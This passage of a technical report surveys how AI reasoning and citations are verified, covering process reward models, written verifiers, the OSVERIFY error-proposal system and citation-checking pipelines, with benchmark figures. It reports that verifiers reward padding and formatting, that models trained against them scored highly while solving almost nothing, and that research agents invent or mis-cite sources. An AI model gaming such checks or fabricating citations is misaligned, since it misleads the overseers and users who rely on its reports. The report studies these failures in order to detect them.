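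The PRM also gets no training examples of what can follow a mistake, because in step 4 of the labelling procedure the program deletes everything after the first error. If the chair plan were used for training, the data would include the error in step 3 but not the unrelated one in step 5. The missing examples probably make the PRM's scores less reliable late in a flawed plan.

Human labels have their own problem, which is that most of them say "correct". In PRM800K, a large human-labelled dataset, this is the label on 73.1% of steps, even though only 14.2% of whole solutions are correct. The usual training loss for one step is

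−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)],

where r is the score and y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. If nothing in a step helps the network tell which it is, the score with the lowest expected loss is the overall share of correct steps, about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the step passes.

Agrawal and colleagues instead trained the network on pairs of next steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same opening. The network learns to score the right step higher. This reduced false acceptances on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%. They also expanded the training data from about 26,000 pairs to 220,000 by using later steps of a solution as wrong answers for earlier positions, so correcting the imbalance may account for only part of the improvement.

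### Formatting and other surface cues

A classifier may learn to recognise features that often accompany correct work, such as tidy layout, instead of correctness itself. To test for this, Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-4o to make eight kinds of edit to solutions from ProcessBench, then checked the edits. Four kinds changed only the wording or the order of phrases within a step, so a good verifier's score should stay the same. The other four damaged the reasoning or its fit with the question, so the score should fall. The table shows the average change in score for seven of the eight kinds.

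| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| New order within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The eighth edit paired each solution with an unrelated question, but the paper reports the results inconsistently. The text and a plot show that Skywork's score usually fell by about 0.8 while Qwen's hardly changed. But the summary table gives average drops of 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen, so it is unclear which PRM handles this case better.

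Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency more than they verify reasoning. The small changes in the first four rows don't support this by themselves, since rewording wouldn't affect a perfect verifier of logic either. Stronger evidence is that each PRM misses damage that the other penalises. Skywork misses most of the unfounded assumptions, and although Qwen's average is high, its score stayed near the original value in many cases. In a separate experiment, models trained to raise these PRMs' scores achieved very high ones but solved almost none of the problems.

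Some of the difference may come from what the scores mean. Qwen's score is the lowest score given to any step, so one bad step is enough to lower it. Skywork's score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and a solution with a pointless assumption may well still reach it.

In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) looked for surface cues inside Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. They first used it to guide seven language models, generating five candidates for each step and keeping the one it scored highest. This helped four standard mathematical models, in some cases raising accuracy by more than 70% in relative terms. It didn't help three reasoning models and reduced accuracy by up to 14%.

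To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity down into thousands of separate features. In one layer, 50 features were reliably more active on text from the reasoning models. Forty of these responded to things like spacing, punctuation and special characters, and the other ten to mathematical content.

The 80% is easy to misread. The researchers selected the 50 features, out of 32,768 in that layer's autoencoder, because they distinguish two kinds of text that differ in formatting, so formatting features were likely to be common among them. The analysis also shows only which features are active, not how much they affect the score. Another result fits the researchers' explanation better. On text from the reasoning models, a linear formula could predict much of the final score from the PRM's second layer, before most of the network's processing.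 On text from the standard models, this became possible only in much later layers.

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of five PRMs on 4,687 mathematical solutions, about half of which they had deliberately corrupted. They padded the solutions with steps that only restated earlier ones, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or added confident phrases such as "clearly". These edits weren't meant to change whether a solution was correct, so they shouldn't change its score.

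Padding raised the score by more than 10% for 48% of solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and 39% with DeepSeek-Math-PRM. Reordering did the same for 33% with Math-Shepherd and 30% with Skywork, and confident phrases did so for at most 14% with any PRM. The fifth PRM, RLHFlow-PRM, was rarely affected, but its scores correlated only weakly with correctness before the edits (0.10, against 0.38 to 0.43 for the others). A small language model prompted to judge each step was more stable. Its correlation with correctness started at 0.34, lower than for those four PRMs, but no edit reduced it by more than 0.014.

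The padding result is compatible with the table above, where extra words hardly moved Qwen's score, because the two tests differed. Tiwari and colleagues added words inside existing steps and used the lowest step score, whereas Shihab and colleagues added whole new steps. Whether new steps can raise the overall score depends on how a system combines step scores.

### Combining step scores

A system that accepts or rejects whole plans needs a rule for combining a PRM's step scores. The table applies five common rules to three invented ten-step plans. In the first plan, every step is sound and scores 0.95. The second has one bad step, which scores 0.1 and comes before the final step. In the third, two steps contradict each other, but each looks fine alone and scores 0.95.

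| Rule | All steps sound | One bad step | Two conflicting steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The mean almost hides the bad step, and padding hides it further. Shihab and colleagues derive the effect. If a plan has k steps with an average score of r̄, adding m steps with an average score of r′ changes the mean by

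(m / (k + m)) × (r′ − r̄).

Adding ten restatements that each score 0.95 to the plan with the bad step raises its mean score from 0.865 to about 0.91, though the error is still there. Restatements that score below the existing mean lower it, as happened with Math-Shepherd.

The product falls sharply at the bad step, but it also falls as a plan gets longer. A sound plan with 60 steps, each scoring 0.95, has a product of 0.046, which is lower than the 0.063 of the ten-step plan with the error. Leaving out a step can also raise the product, which is a problem for a verifier that should catch omissions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) gives the example of four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Their product is 0.45, but without the third step it is 0.65, whether or not the argument needed that step.

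Deleting a step can also change the scores of the others, so Zheng measured the whole effect. Zheng replaced one of the 32 candidate solutions to each problem with a copy of another that had a step deleted, and recorded how often this changed which solution the system picked. Across all 14 combinations of seven scorers and two problem sets, the pick changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. For the Qwen scorer, the differences were only 1 to 2 points and could be due to chance. The two rules also led to almost the same share of correct answers with that scorer, so the instability doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. The scorers are still somewhat sensitive to missing steps, since deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting a redundant one.

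Taking the minimum step score is the best way to catch a single bad step, but it makes the verdict depend on one score. If the PRM wrongly gives a sound step 0.1, the verifier rejects the plan.

None of the rules can distinguish the third plan from the first, because they receive only the step scores, which are identical for both plans. The step scorer has to find the conflict before the rules are applied. It can do this because a PRM reads the preceding steps when it scores the current one, and Qwen's large drop when numbers in the question didn't match the solution shows that such checks sometimes work. If the scorer misses the conflict, the rules can't recover it. A system could also score pairs of steps, much as the plan verifier of Hao and colleagues gives a risk for each link.

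### A verdict without a reason

A yes/no verdict carries at most one bit of information. For a ten-step plan, reporting the first faulty step, or that there is none, means choosing among eleven possibilities, which takes up to 3.5 bits. A PRM can report this, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the step.

A classifier's short output makes its missed errors harder to notice, though it doesn't itself cause them. The only way to check a score of 0.999 is to redo the work. The written check in the streaming example gives $16 as the correct price of the bundle, which anyone can confirm with a short calculation.

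A model's written reasons are useful even when they are wrong. Sun, Yeo and colleagues describe a circular solution to a problem about toy cars and trucks, which GPT-6 Astra graded as flawless. Its explanation cited a valid equation that wasn't in the solution. The researchers could tell from the grade alone that the model had made a mistake, but they needed the explanation to see why.

### Error signals inside the model

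All of the classifiers so far read text. A classifier can also read the internal activity of the model that wrote the text, and there is evidence that this activity contains signs of errors. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They replaced parts of the network with easier-to-interpret versions and made a graph of which internal features influenced each other as the model wrote each step. They then trained a small classifier on properties of the graphs, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.

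AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 50%. On synthetic arithmetic, the graph classifier reached an AUROC of 92.5%, against 76.5% for the best alternative. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, it reached 70.2%, against 62.6%. Simple classifiers trained on the model's average internal activity did little better than guessing.

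An AUROC of 70% is too low for most practical purposes. To catch 95% of the wrong steps on GSM8K, the graph classifier would also have to flag about 80% of the right ones. Zhao and colleagues also describe the method as too computationally intensive for everyday use, and it requires full access to the model that wrote the steps. It is mainly useful as a research tool. In one case, the model multiplied too early when evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The researchers traced this to a feature associated with multiplication and switched it off, and the model then got the right answer. This suggests that the signal is, at least sometimes, part of the cause of the error and not just a by-product.

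The signal doesn't transfer well between tasks. A classifier trained only on arithmetic scored 57.0% on GSM8K, below the best simple alternative, and one trained on boolean logic scored 44.4%, which is worse than guessing. A single classifier trained on all three kinds of problem scored 70.6% on GSM8K and 90.5% on arithmetic. One classifier can therefore learn the different signs of error, but only if its training data covers each kind of task. For plans that mix schedules, prices and citations, a developer would probably need labelled examples of errors in each.

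## How does a verifier that reasons in writing find a faulty step?

One mathematics problem asks for a whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A model-written solution subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, which is right. It then asserts that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) for every angle θ, which turns cos 208° into cos 28°. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, to find the first faulty step. The model went through the solution in order, restating each claim and checking whether it held. At the asserted identity it tried θ = 30°, found that the two sides have opposite signs, and named that step as the first error. (The correct n is 152.)

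Most generative verifiers follow this pattern of restating each step's claim, checking it against the problem and the earlier steps, and giving a verdict. The test with 30° appears nowhere in the solution, so the verifier had to generate it, which it could do because it writes out its reasoning.

### From a written check to a score

A system that ranks plans or applies a threshold needs a numerical score. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes ThinkPRM, a verifier that, like many generative verifiers, computes its score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". ThinkPRM first writes its check, and the program then adds the question "Is the solution correct?" If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.06 and "no" a probability of 0.90, the score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.90), or about 0.06. ThinkPRM may write a different check and reach a different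 score each time, so it can also average the scores from several checks. In the paper's tests on choosing the best of several solutions, averaging four checks helped, but averaging eight was hardly better than four.

Voting is simpler and doesn't require access to the probabilities. A developer runs the verifier several times and uses the share of runs that reject the solution as the rejection score. If 5 of 16 runs reject it, the score is 0.31.

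Neither number is automatically calibrated. Khalifa and colleagues warn that scores from a single check tend to bunch near 0 and 1.

### Training on 1% of the labels

Ordinary reasoning models often fail as verifiers for mundane reasons. Khalifa and colleagues found that some tried to solve the problem from scratch, repeated themselves until they ran out of space, or never gave a usable verdict. To train ThinkPRM, they collected examples of checks that had gone well:

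1. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote several checks of solutions from PRM800K, the large human-labelled dataset.
2. A program kept a check only if it was reasonably short, gave a verdict on every step, and agreed with the human label every time.
3. The researchers stopped at 1,000 checks, about half of them for correct solutions, and fine-tuned other models on these.

The 1,000 checks contain about 8,100 step labels, roughly 1% of the 712,000 in the full dataset. The model wrote the explanations, and the human labels were used only to filter them, so some checks may contain correct verdicts based on bad reasoning.

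The table shows F1 scores on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, with the share of unusable outputs in brackets.

| Base model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 (51.4%) | 76.3 (1.4%) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.8 (18.2%) | 73.4 (1.1%) |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 72.8 (13.3%) | 87.3 (2.3%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 (7.9%) | 73.1 (15.1%) |

Much of the smallest model's gain probably comes from learning to finish with a verdict. That can't explain all the gains from training, since QwQ produced more unusable outputs after training and still gained 22 points.

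These scores are for yes/no verdicts on whole solutions, not for locating the error, so they aren't comparable with the usual ProcessBench scores. The reported score for random guessing, 39.1, suggests that correct solutions are the positive class. A better prompt would have closed some of the gap, since asking the untrained 14-billion-parameter model for the first bad step raised its score from 72.8 to 77.7.

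In a more telling comparison, ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than a discriminative PRM built on the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels. It also did better at picking answers to physics questions (by 8%) and programming problems (by 4.5%), although both verifiers had trained only on mathematics. The physics test had only 86 questions, but the results suggest that a model can use its existing reasoning ability more fully when it reasons in writing.

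In the PRMBench comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version of ThinkPRM caught only half of the flawed steps. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM marks one step as wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps as wrong.

### Testing for the first error or for every error

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues ask verifiers to find only the first faulty step because it is debatable whether the steps after it are correct. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2 instead of x = 3 and then makes no new mistakes in its algebra with x = 2, experts could reasonably call that algebra right or wrong.

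The drawback is that a verifier can stop after the first error. In the chair plan, it would get full marks for flagging the misread delivery time in step 3, even if it missed that step 5 orders 50 chairs too few. ProcessBench may also be easier than real checking, because the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions for which no three of up to five experts agreed on a label.

Hard2Verify labels every step. Pandit and colleagues count any step that builds on a mistake as wrong, which settles the debatable cases. They also require each step to justify its claims, so "X follows from Y" fails if the solution never established Y.

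The errors in both benchmarks are natural, meaning that models made them while trying to solve the problem. PRMBench instead uses a language model to insert errors into correct solutions. Injected errors are easy to label because the researchers know where they are, but they may not resemble the mistakes models make when solving problems. Hard2Verify's errors come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the strongest models when the researchers collected the errors.

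A verifier's score for finding the first error can differ greatly between benchmarks. The classifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had a Balanced F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The score of Llama-3.3-70B, which writes its checks, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Weak verifiers did badly on Hard2Verify because they marked nearly every step as correct.

More recent scores come from Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*. They are for judging every step.

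| Verifier | Balanced F1 on Hard2Verify |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 |

When Claude Opus 4.6 flagged a step, it was right 82% of the time, but it found only 62.5% of the flawed steps. These two rates were closer together for GPT-5.4. With the original Hard2Verify prompt, it scored 85.3, almost the same as the 85.8 that Pandit and colleagues reported for GPT-5 a year earlier. Mistakes in the labels may partly explain the lack of progress. A later team, whose method this report describes below, re-examined the 42 solutions that Hard2Verify lists as fully correct and found errors in five.

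How a developer asks for the check also affects how well a model finds errors. When Pandit and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge every step and then took the first one it flagged, its score for finding the first error rose from 52.5 to 62.8. GPT-5 also improved, but several weaker models got worse. Letting a model reason for longer helped more consistently, and raised the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on judging every step from 61.5 to 74.6.

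### Too lenient, too strict, or wrong about where

A verifier can pass a bad step, reject a good one, or correctly reject a solution while blaming the wrong step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the first two errors as a matter of strictness. In one of its examples, a solution simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. Qwen3-8B repeated the wrong result in its check and called the step correct. In another example, the model rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area over a quibble about which side was the length.

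In both cases the written check seems to justify a verdict that the model had already reached. To test this, the researchers had verifiers check the same flawed solutions 16 times and kept cases where a verifier sometimes caught the error and sometimes passed the whole solution. They recorded the network's internal activity at the paragraph break just before the verifier discussed the bad step. They used the average difference in activity between the two outcomes as a direction, and added it to the network's activity during new checks. This made the verifier stricter, and on the x + 44 example it now did the calculation and found the error.

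So the verifier's leaning before it starts a paragraph affects its verdict. The writing also helps, since the stricter verifier caught the error by writing out the arithmetic. But greater strictness also caused more false rejections. The researchers therefore added a small classifier that predicts whether a solution is right, and adjusted the verifier's strictness accordingly. With Qwen3-1.7B on ProcessBench, this method scored 3.7 points higher than voting and used a quarter of the computation.

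A verifier's strictness also depends on whose solution it is checking. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of wrong solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which a verifier can notice, while strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

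Harder problems mainly led verifiers to reject more correct solutions. Case studies suggest this happens because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct solution when their own answer is wrong. A stronger verifier didn't always help, and on the hardest problems GPT-4o helped little more than a model with 7 billion parameters. These models are now old, and the study counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, so it doesn't measure how well verifiers catch bad reasoning behind a right answer.

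A verifier may correctly reject a proof for a bad reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on model-written proofs. The model rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its reason and the location it gave both matched the experts' for only 55.1% of all invalid proofs. In about a quarter of its correct rejections, someone who followed its advice might have repaired the wrong part of the proof.

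### Naming an error before judging it

Searching a long solution for anything that might be wrong is harder than deciding whether one particular objection is right. The OSVERIFY system in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) relies on this difference.

A re-examination of the Hard2Verify benchmark provides a good example. One proof concerns a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. It includes the claim that the pieces must be parallel strips, which the benchmark's annotators had accepted. But a wide rectangle on top of two squares is a counterexample. Only the squares have a corner at the point where all three pieces meet, so the arrangement obeys the rule without being made of strips. To find the error, a reader has to single out this claim from the rest of the proof. Once someone has pointed out the claim and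 the counterexample, a quick sketch is enough to confirm the error.

OSVERIFY is meant for situations where models produce many solutions, few are valid, and experts have time to read only some of them. The aim is to reject as many invalid solutions as possible while keeping false rejections below a fixed limit. If a share p of solutions is valid, D is the detection rate and F is the false-rejection rate, then the number of solutions experts must read for each valid one they receive is

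1 + (1 − p)(1 − D) / (p(1 − F)).

With p = 10% and F = 5%, a reader goes through almost seven solutions for each valid one if the detection rate is 38%, and about two if it is 90%.

The system works as follows:

1. A model splits the solution in two at a suitable point, then splits each part again, unless a part is too small to divide. With the whole solution included, this gives up to seven overlapping passages.
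2. For each passage, a proposer looks for specific errors. It can still see the problem and the whole solution. It has to quote the faulty text, explain what is wrong, and say how this affects the conclusion.
3. The system merges identical proposals.
4. A validator reads the problem, the solution and one proposed error. It labels the error as not real, minor or substantial, and repeats this judgment 16 times.

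Let G(x, y, u) be the errors proposed for passage u of solution y to problem x. The full set of proposals is

G(x, y) = ⋃ᵤ G(x, y, u).

For each proposed error g, let q(g) be the probability that the validator labels it substantial, which the system estimates from the 16 judgments. The rejection score of the solution is

S(x, y) = max q(g), taken over all g in G(x, y),

or 0 if there are no proposals. The system rejects the solution if S(x, y) is at or above a threshold t.

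With the maximum, as with the minimum of a PRM's step scores, a single serious error can decide the verdict. But each proposed error is also another chance to wrongly reject a valid solution. If the proposer reports five nonexistent errors and the validator has an independent 2% chance of wrongly confirming each, the system rejects the solution almost 10% of the time. Under the validator's instructions, wrongly rejecting a solution is therefore worse than missing an error, and a counterexample counts only if it satisfies all the conditions of the claim it is meant to disprove.

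To test their premise, Nie and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b on research-level problems. Its AUROC was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors, but these are different tasks with different labels. Humans labelled the solutions, whereas GPT-6 Astra decided which proposed errors were real. The 0.90 also excludes errors that the proposer missed.

Testing the full system is fairer, because it has to find the errors as well. The table shows the share of invalid solutions the system rejects when it may reject at most 5% of valid ones. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems.

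| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 votes on the whole solution | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVERIFY | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVERIFY with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, 16 votes on the whole solution | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVERIFY | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

OSVERIFY with gpt-oss-120b let 52% fewer invalid solutions reach the experts than voting did on Putnam100, but only 34% fewer on the research problems. Training the validator raised these reductions to 83% and 41%. Nie and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on 1,687 proposed errors, rewarding it when its label was right. More than 60% of those errors came from other Putnam problems, which may explain why training helped most on Putnam100. Training didn't help on Hard2Verify, where the untrained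 validator already confirmed nearly all the real errors the proposer found.

The researchers deliberately chose weaker models to imitate problems that are too hard for the verifier to solve reliably, so the percentages don't show the best that current models can do. The samples are also small. Putnam100 has 50 valid solutions, so the 5% limit allows only two false rejections. The researchers also picked the threshold using the same solutions on which they reported the results. When they repeated the Putnam test with a threshold chosen on 100 other valid solutions, OSVERIFY rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and two of the 50 valid ones, which is close to the main result.

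The researchers also used OSVERIFY with stronger models to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found non-trivial mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. This shows that the method can find errors that earlier checks missed, but it doesn't show how many false alarms experts would have to sort through.

On Hard2Verify, OSVERIFY used about 187,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per solution: 52,000 for splitting, 44,000 for proposing errors and 92,000 for judging them. It did better than voting when both were allowed the same number of tokens.

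### Why more votes stop helping

Voting on the whole solution soon reaches a limit. When Nie and colleagues raised the number of votes from 16 to 64, gpt-oss-120b's detection rate on Putnam100 went from 41.4% to 39.7%, and on the research problems it stayed at 35.6%. (These figures differ slightly from the table because the researchers sampled the votes differently.)

Taking more votes from a verifier reduces random error but doesn't correct its systematic mistakes. Suppose a verifier rejects a certain flawed solution 30% of the time and a certain sound one 40% of the time. With 16 votes, either measured rate could easily be off by 10 percentage points or more. With 64, the estimates are about twice as precise, so the flawed solution is even more likely to score higher than the sound one.

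Majority voting on individual steps can also discard correct findings, because two checks may each find a real error but flag different steps. Wang and colleagues found that majority voting among several models detected only 38% to 63% of flawed steps. Collecting every step that any model had flagged worked much better, as did letting the models discuss their findings. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 on Hard2Verify after a discussion, against 69.3 for the best single copy. Copies of one model evidently miss different errors from run to run, and a second stage can use these differences if the first keeps every flagged step.

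A verifier that checks only the steps suggested by a detector can't find errors the detector missed. *AndroidFlux* (2026) uses a similar method on records of agents operating a phone. A detector reads ten screenshots at a time and suggests faulty steps, and a verifier then compares each suggestion with what the screen showed. The verifier raised the share of correct flags from 87.2% to 90.8%, but the system still found only about half of the errors.

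### Errors that a written check can't settle

A written check can report an error that doesn't exist, and repeating the check doesn't always expose the mistake. When Nie and colleagues allowed no false rejections, OSVERIFY with the untrained validator couldn't reject any invalid solutions on Putnam100. This implies that for at least one valid solution, the validator confirmed a non-existent error in all 16 judgments. Training the validator raised the detection rate under the same condition to 85.8%.

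Verifiers may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the solution. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may simply be harder to detect. They also found that models judge steps correctly more often than they write correct steps. This is weak evidence of skill at verification, because a verifier that approved every step would be right exactly as often as the writer was.

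For plans, the most serious limit of written checks is that they can't consult a source that isn't in the input, a limit classifiers share. In the chair plan, a proposer might object that sheet A doesn't promise delivery in 4 days. But OSVERIFY's validator has no access to the sheet and is instructed to label any objection it can't verify as not real. This rule protects sound solutions from invented errors, but here it would make the system dismiss a correct objection.

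## How is a wrong-source citation caught?

A verifier must open sheet A to reject step 3 of the chair plan, because the sheet lists 10 days, not 4. Each citation takes one lookup, and a research report can contain hundreds of citations, so developers automate the lookups. They use simple programs where they can and a language model where a step needs judgment.

### From the link to the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built a pipeline for checking reports by deep research agents. Its work can be divided into five stages:

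1. An ordinary program splits the report into sentences and pairs each one with its citations. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also applies it to the uncited sentences before it.
2. The program tests whether each link opens.
3. It downloads the text of the page.
4. A language model reads up to 5,000 characters of that text and judges whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence.
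5. A language model judges whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. The sentence fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention the fact or leaves the matter uncertain.

Each test removes some errors and lets others through. The table uses variations on the chair plan.

| Test | What it catches | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the link open? | A price sheet that doesn't exist | A link to a sheet about tents |
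| Is the page on topic? | The sheet about tents | Sheet A, cited for delivery in 4 days |
| Does the page support the claim? | Sheet A, cited for delivery in 4 days | A sheet that itself gives the wrong delivery time |

The first stage can also cause errors. A sentence with no citation never reaches the later tests, and the rule for uncited sentences may pair a sentence with a page that its writer wasn't relying on.

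*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which only the last test finds the error. A report describes the Taylor series as a finite sum of terms that approximates a function near a point, and cites an online calculus textbook. The link opens and the page covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums.

### Links that don't open

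A dead link may point to a page that has since disappeared or to one that never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated the two by looking up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called a link stale if the archive had a copy and counted it as invented otherwise.

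For ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, between 5.4% and 18.5% of links didn't open, and between 3.0% and 13.3% of all links were apparently invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode had the highest rate of invention. OpenAI's deep research agent also had many dead links (10.1%), but about two-thirds of them were stale, which suggests it had found real pages through an outdated index. Four other OpenAI models had no stale links, so all their dead links were probably made up.

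It is doubtful that the rates of invention Rao and colleagues report are lower bounds, as they describe them, because they also count a real page as invented if the archive never saved it. The models they tested are from 2025 or earlier.

Dead links are easy to fix. Researchers gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their citations before answering. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same tests but kept proposing links that had already failed, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. And since it tests only whether a page exists, a model could pass the test by replacing a dead link with a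 working one that doesn't support the claim.

### Working links that don't support the claim

Onweller and colleagues ran their pipeline on reports by 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported the claims in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026) found a similar range in *DeepTRACE*, with citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across the systems they audited. Someone who clicks on a few links and skims the pages will therefore greatly overestimate how often the sources support the claims.

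Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models and found that more searching reduced the share of citations that supported their claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper summarises this as a drop of about 42%, but that figure is the average of two falls in percentage points, 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. That is plausible, but a model that searches more may also attempt more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The figures for two tool calls are probably based on few citations.

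Keeping the original wording available should help if the problem is mixed-up sources. Hirsch and colleagues, who traced citation errors to individual agents, gave the orchestrator raw excerpts instead of another agent's notes and told it not to use uncited information. Together, these changes raised the share of supported claims by about 5 percentage points.

### Which model should do the judging?

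Leung and colleagues tested whether the last two judgments need an expensive model. They had a model write a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and altered about 60% of its cited claims. Some alterations changed a date or reversed cause and effect, while others replaced the source with a page on the wrong topic. The report contained 624 pairs of a claim and a citation, and each pair needed two labels, one for relevance and one for support. Six models proposed the labels. A person reviewed all 1,248 and decided the 378 on which the models disagreed.

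Eight models then judged every pair. In the table, sound citations are the positive class for F1, and cost is relative to the cheapest judge.

| Judge | Relative cost | F1 on relevance | F1 on support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.708 |
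| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 |

GPT-5-mini did best on relevance and cost about 1/23 as much as Claude Opus 4.6. On support, the 95% confidence intervals of all eight judges overlap, so the benchmark doesn't show whether any judge is better than the rest. The intervals are wide because only about 115 of the 624 pairs were actually supported.

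Because 79.3% of the pages were relevant, a judge that passed every page would have a relevance F1 of 0.885, higher than six of the eight judges. GPT-5-mini's lead is still probably real, since it also comes first on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Some of the low scores may come from the prompt, which asked both whether the page was on topic and whether it provided "supporting information". A strict judge could reasonably reject an on-topic page that contradicted the claim.

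Two judges with similar F1 scores can make very different mistakes. At judging whether a source supports a claim, GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 of 0.671 and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.649. But GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18% of supported claims, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. The published figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 71 of the 509 unsupported claims and GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 12. A developer who mainly wants to stop wrong-source citations would therefore choose GPT-OSS-120B, even though it had the lowest F1.

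On average, the eight judges detected about 86% of the subtlest alterations, such as crediting a discovery to the wrong person, and close to 100% of plain reversals of a fact. Leung and colleagues conclude that rejecting sound citations is a bigger problem than missing bad ones. If the judge in the study by Onweller and colleagues was similarly strict, models cite more accurately than the study reported. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 20% of supported claims and accepts 5% of unsupported ones. If it passes 54% of citations, about the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, then 65% of the claims are actually supported. Such strictness would lower the results at every search depth, so it wouldn't explain why they fall as searching increases.

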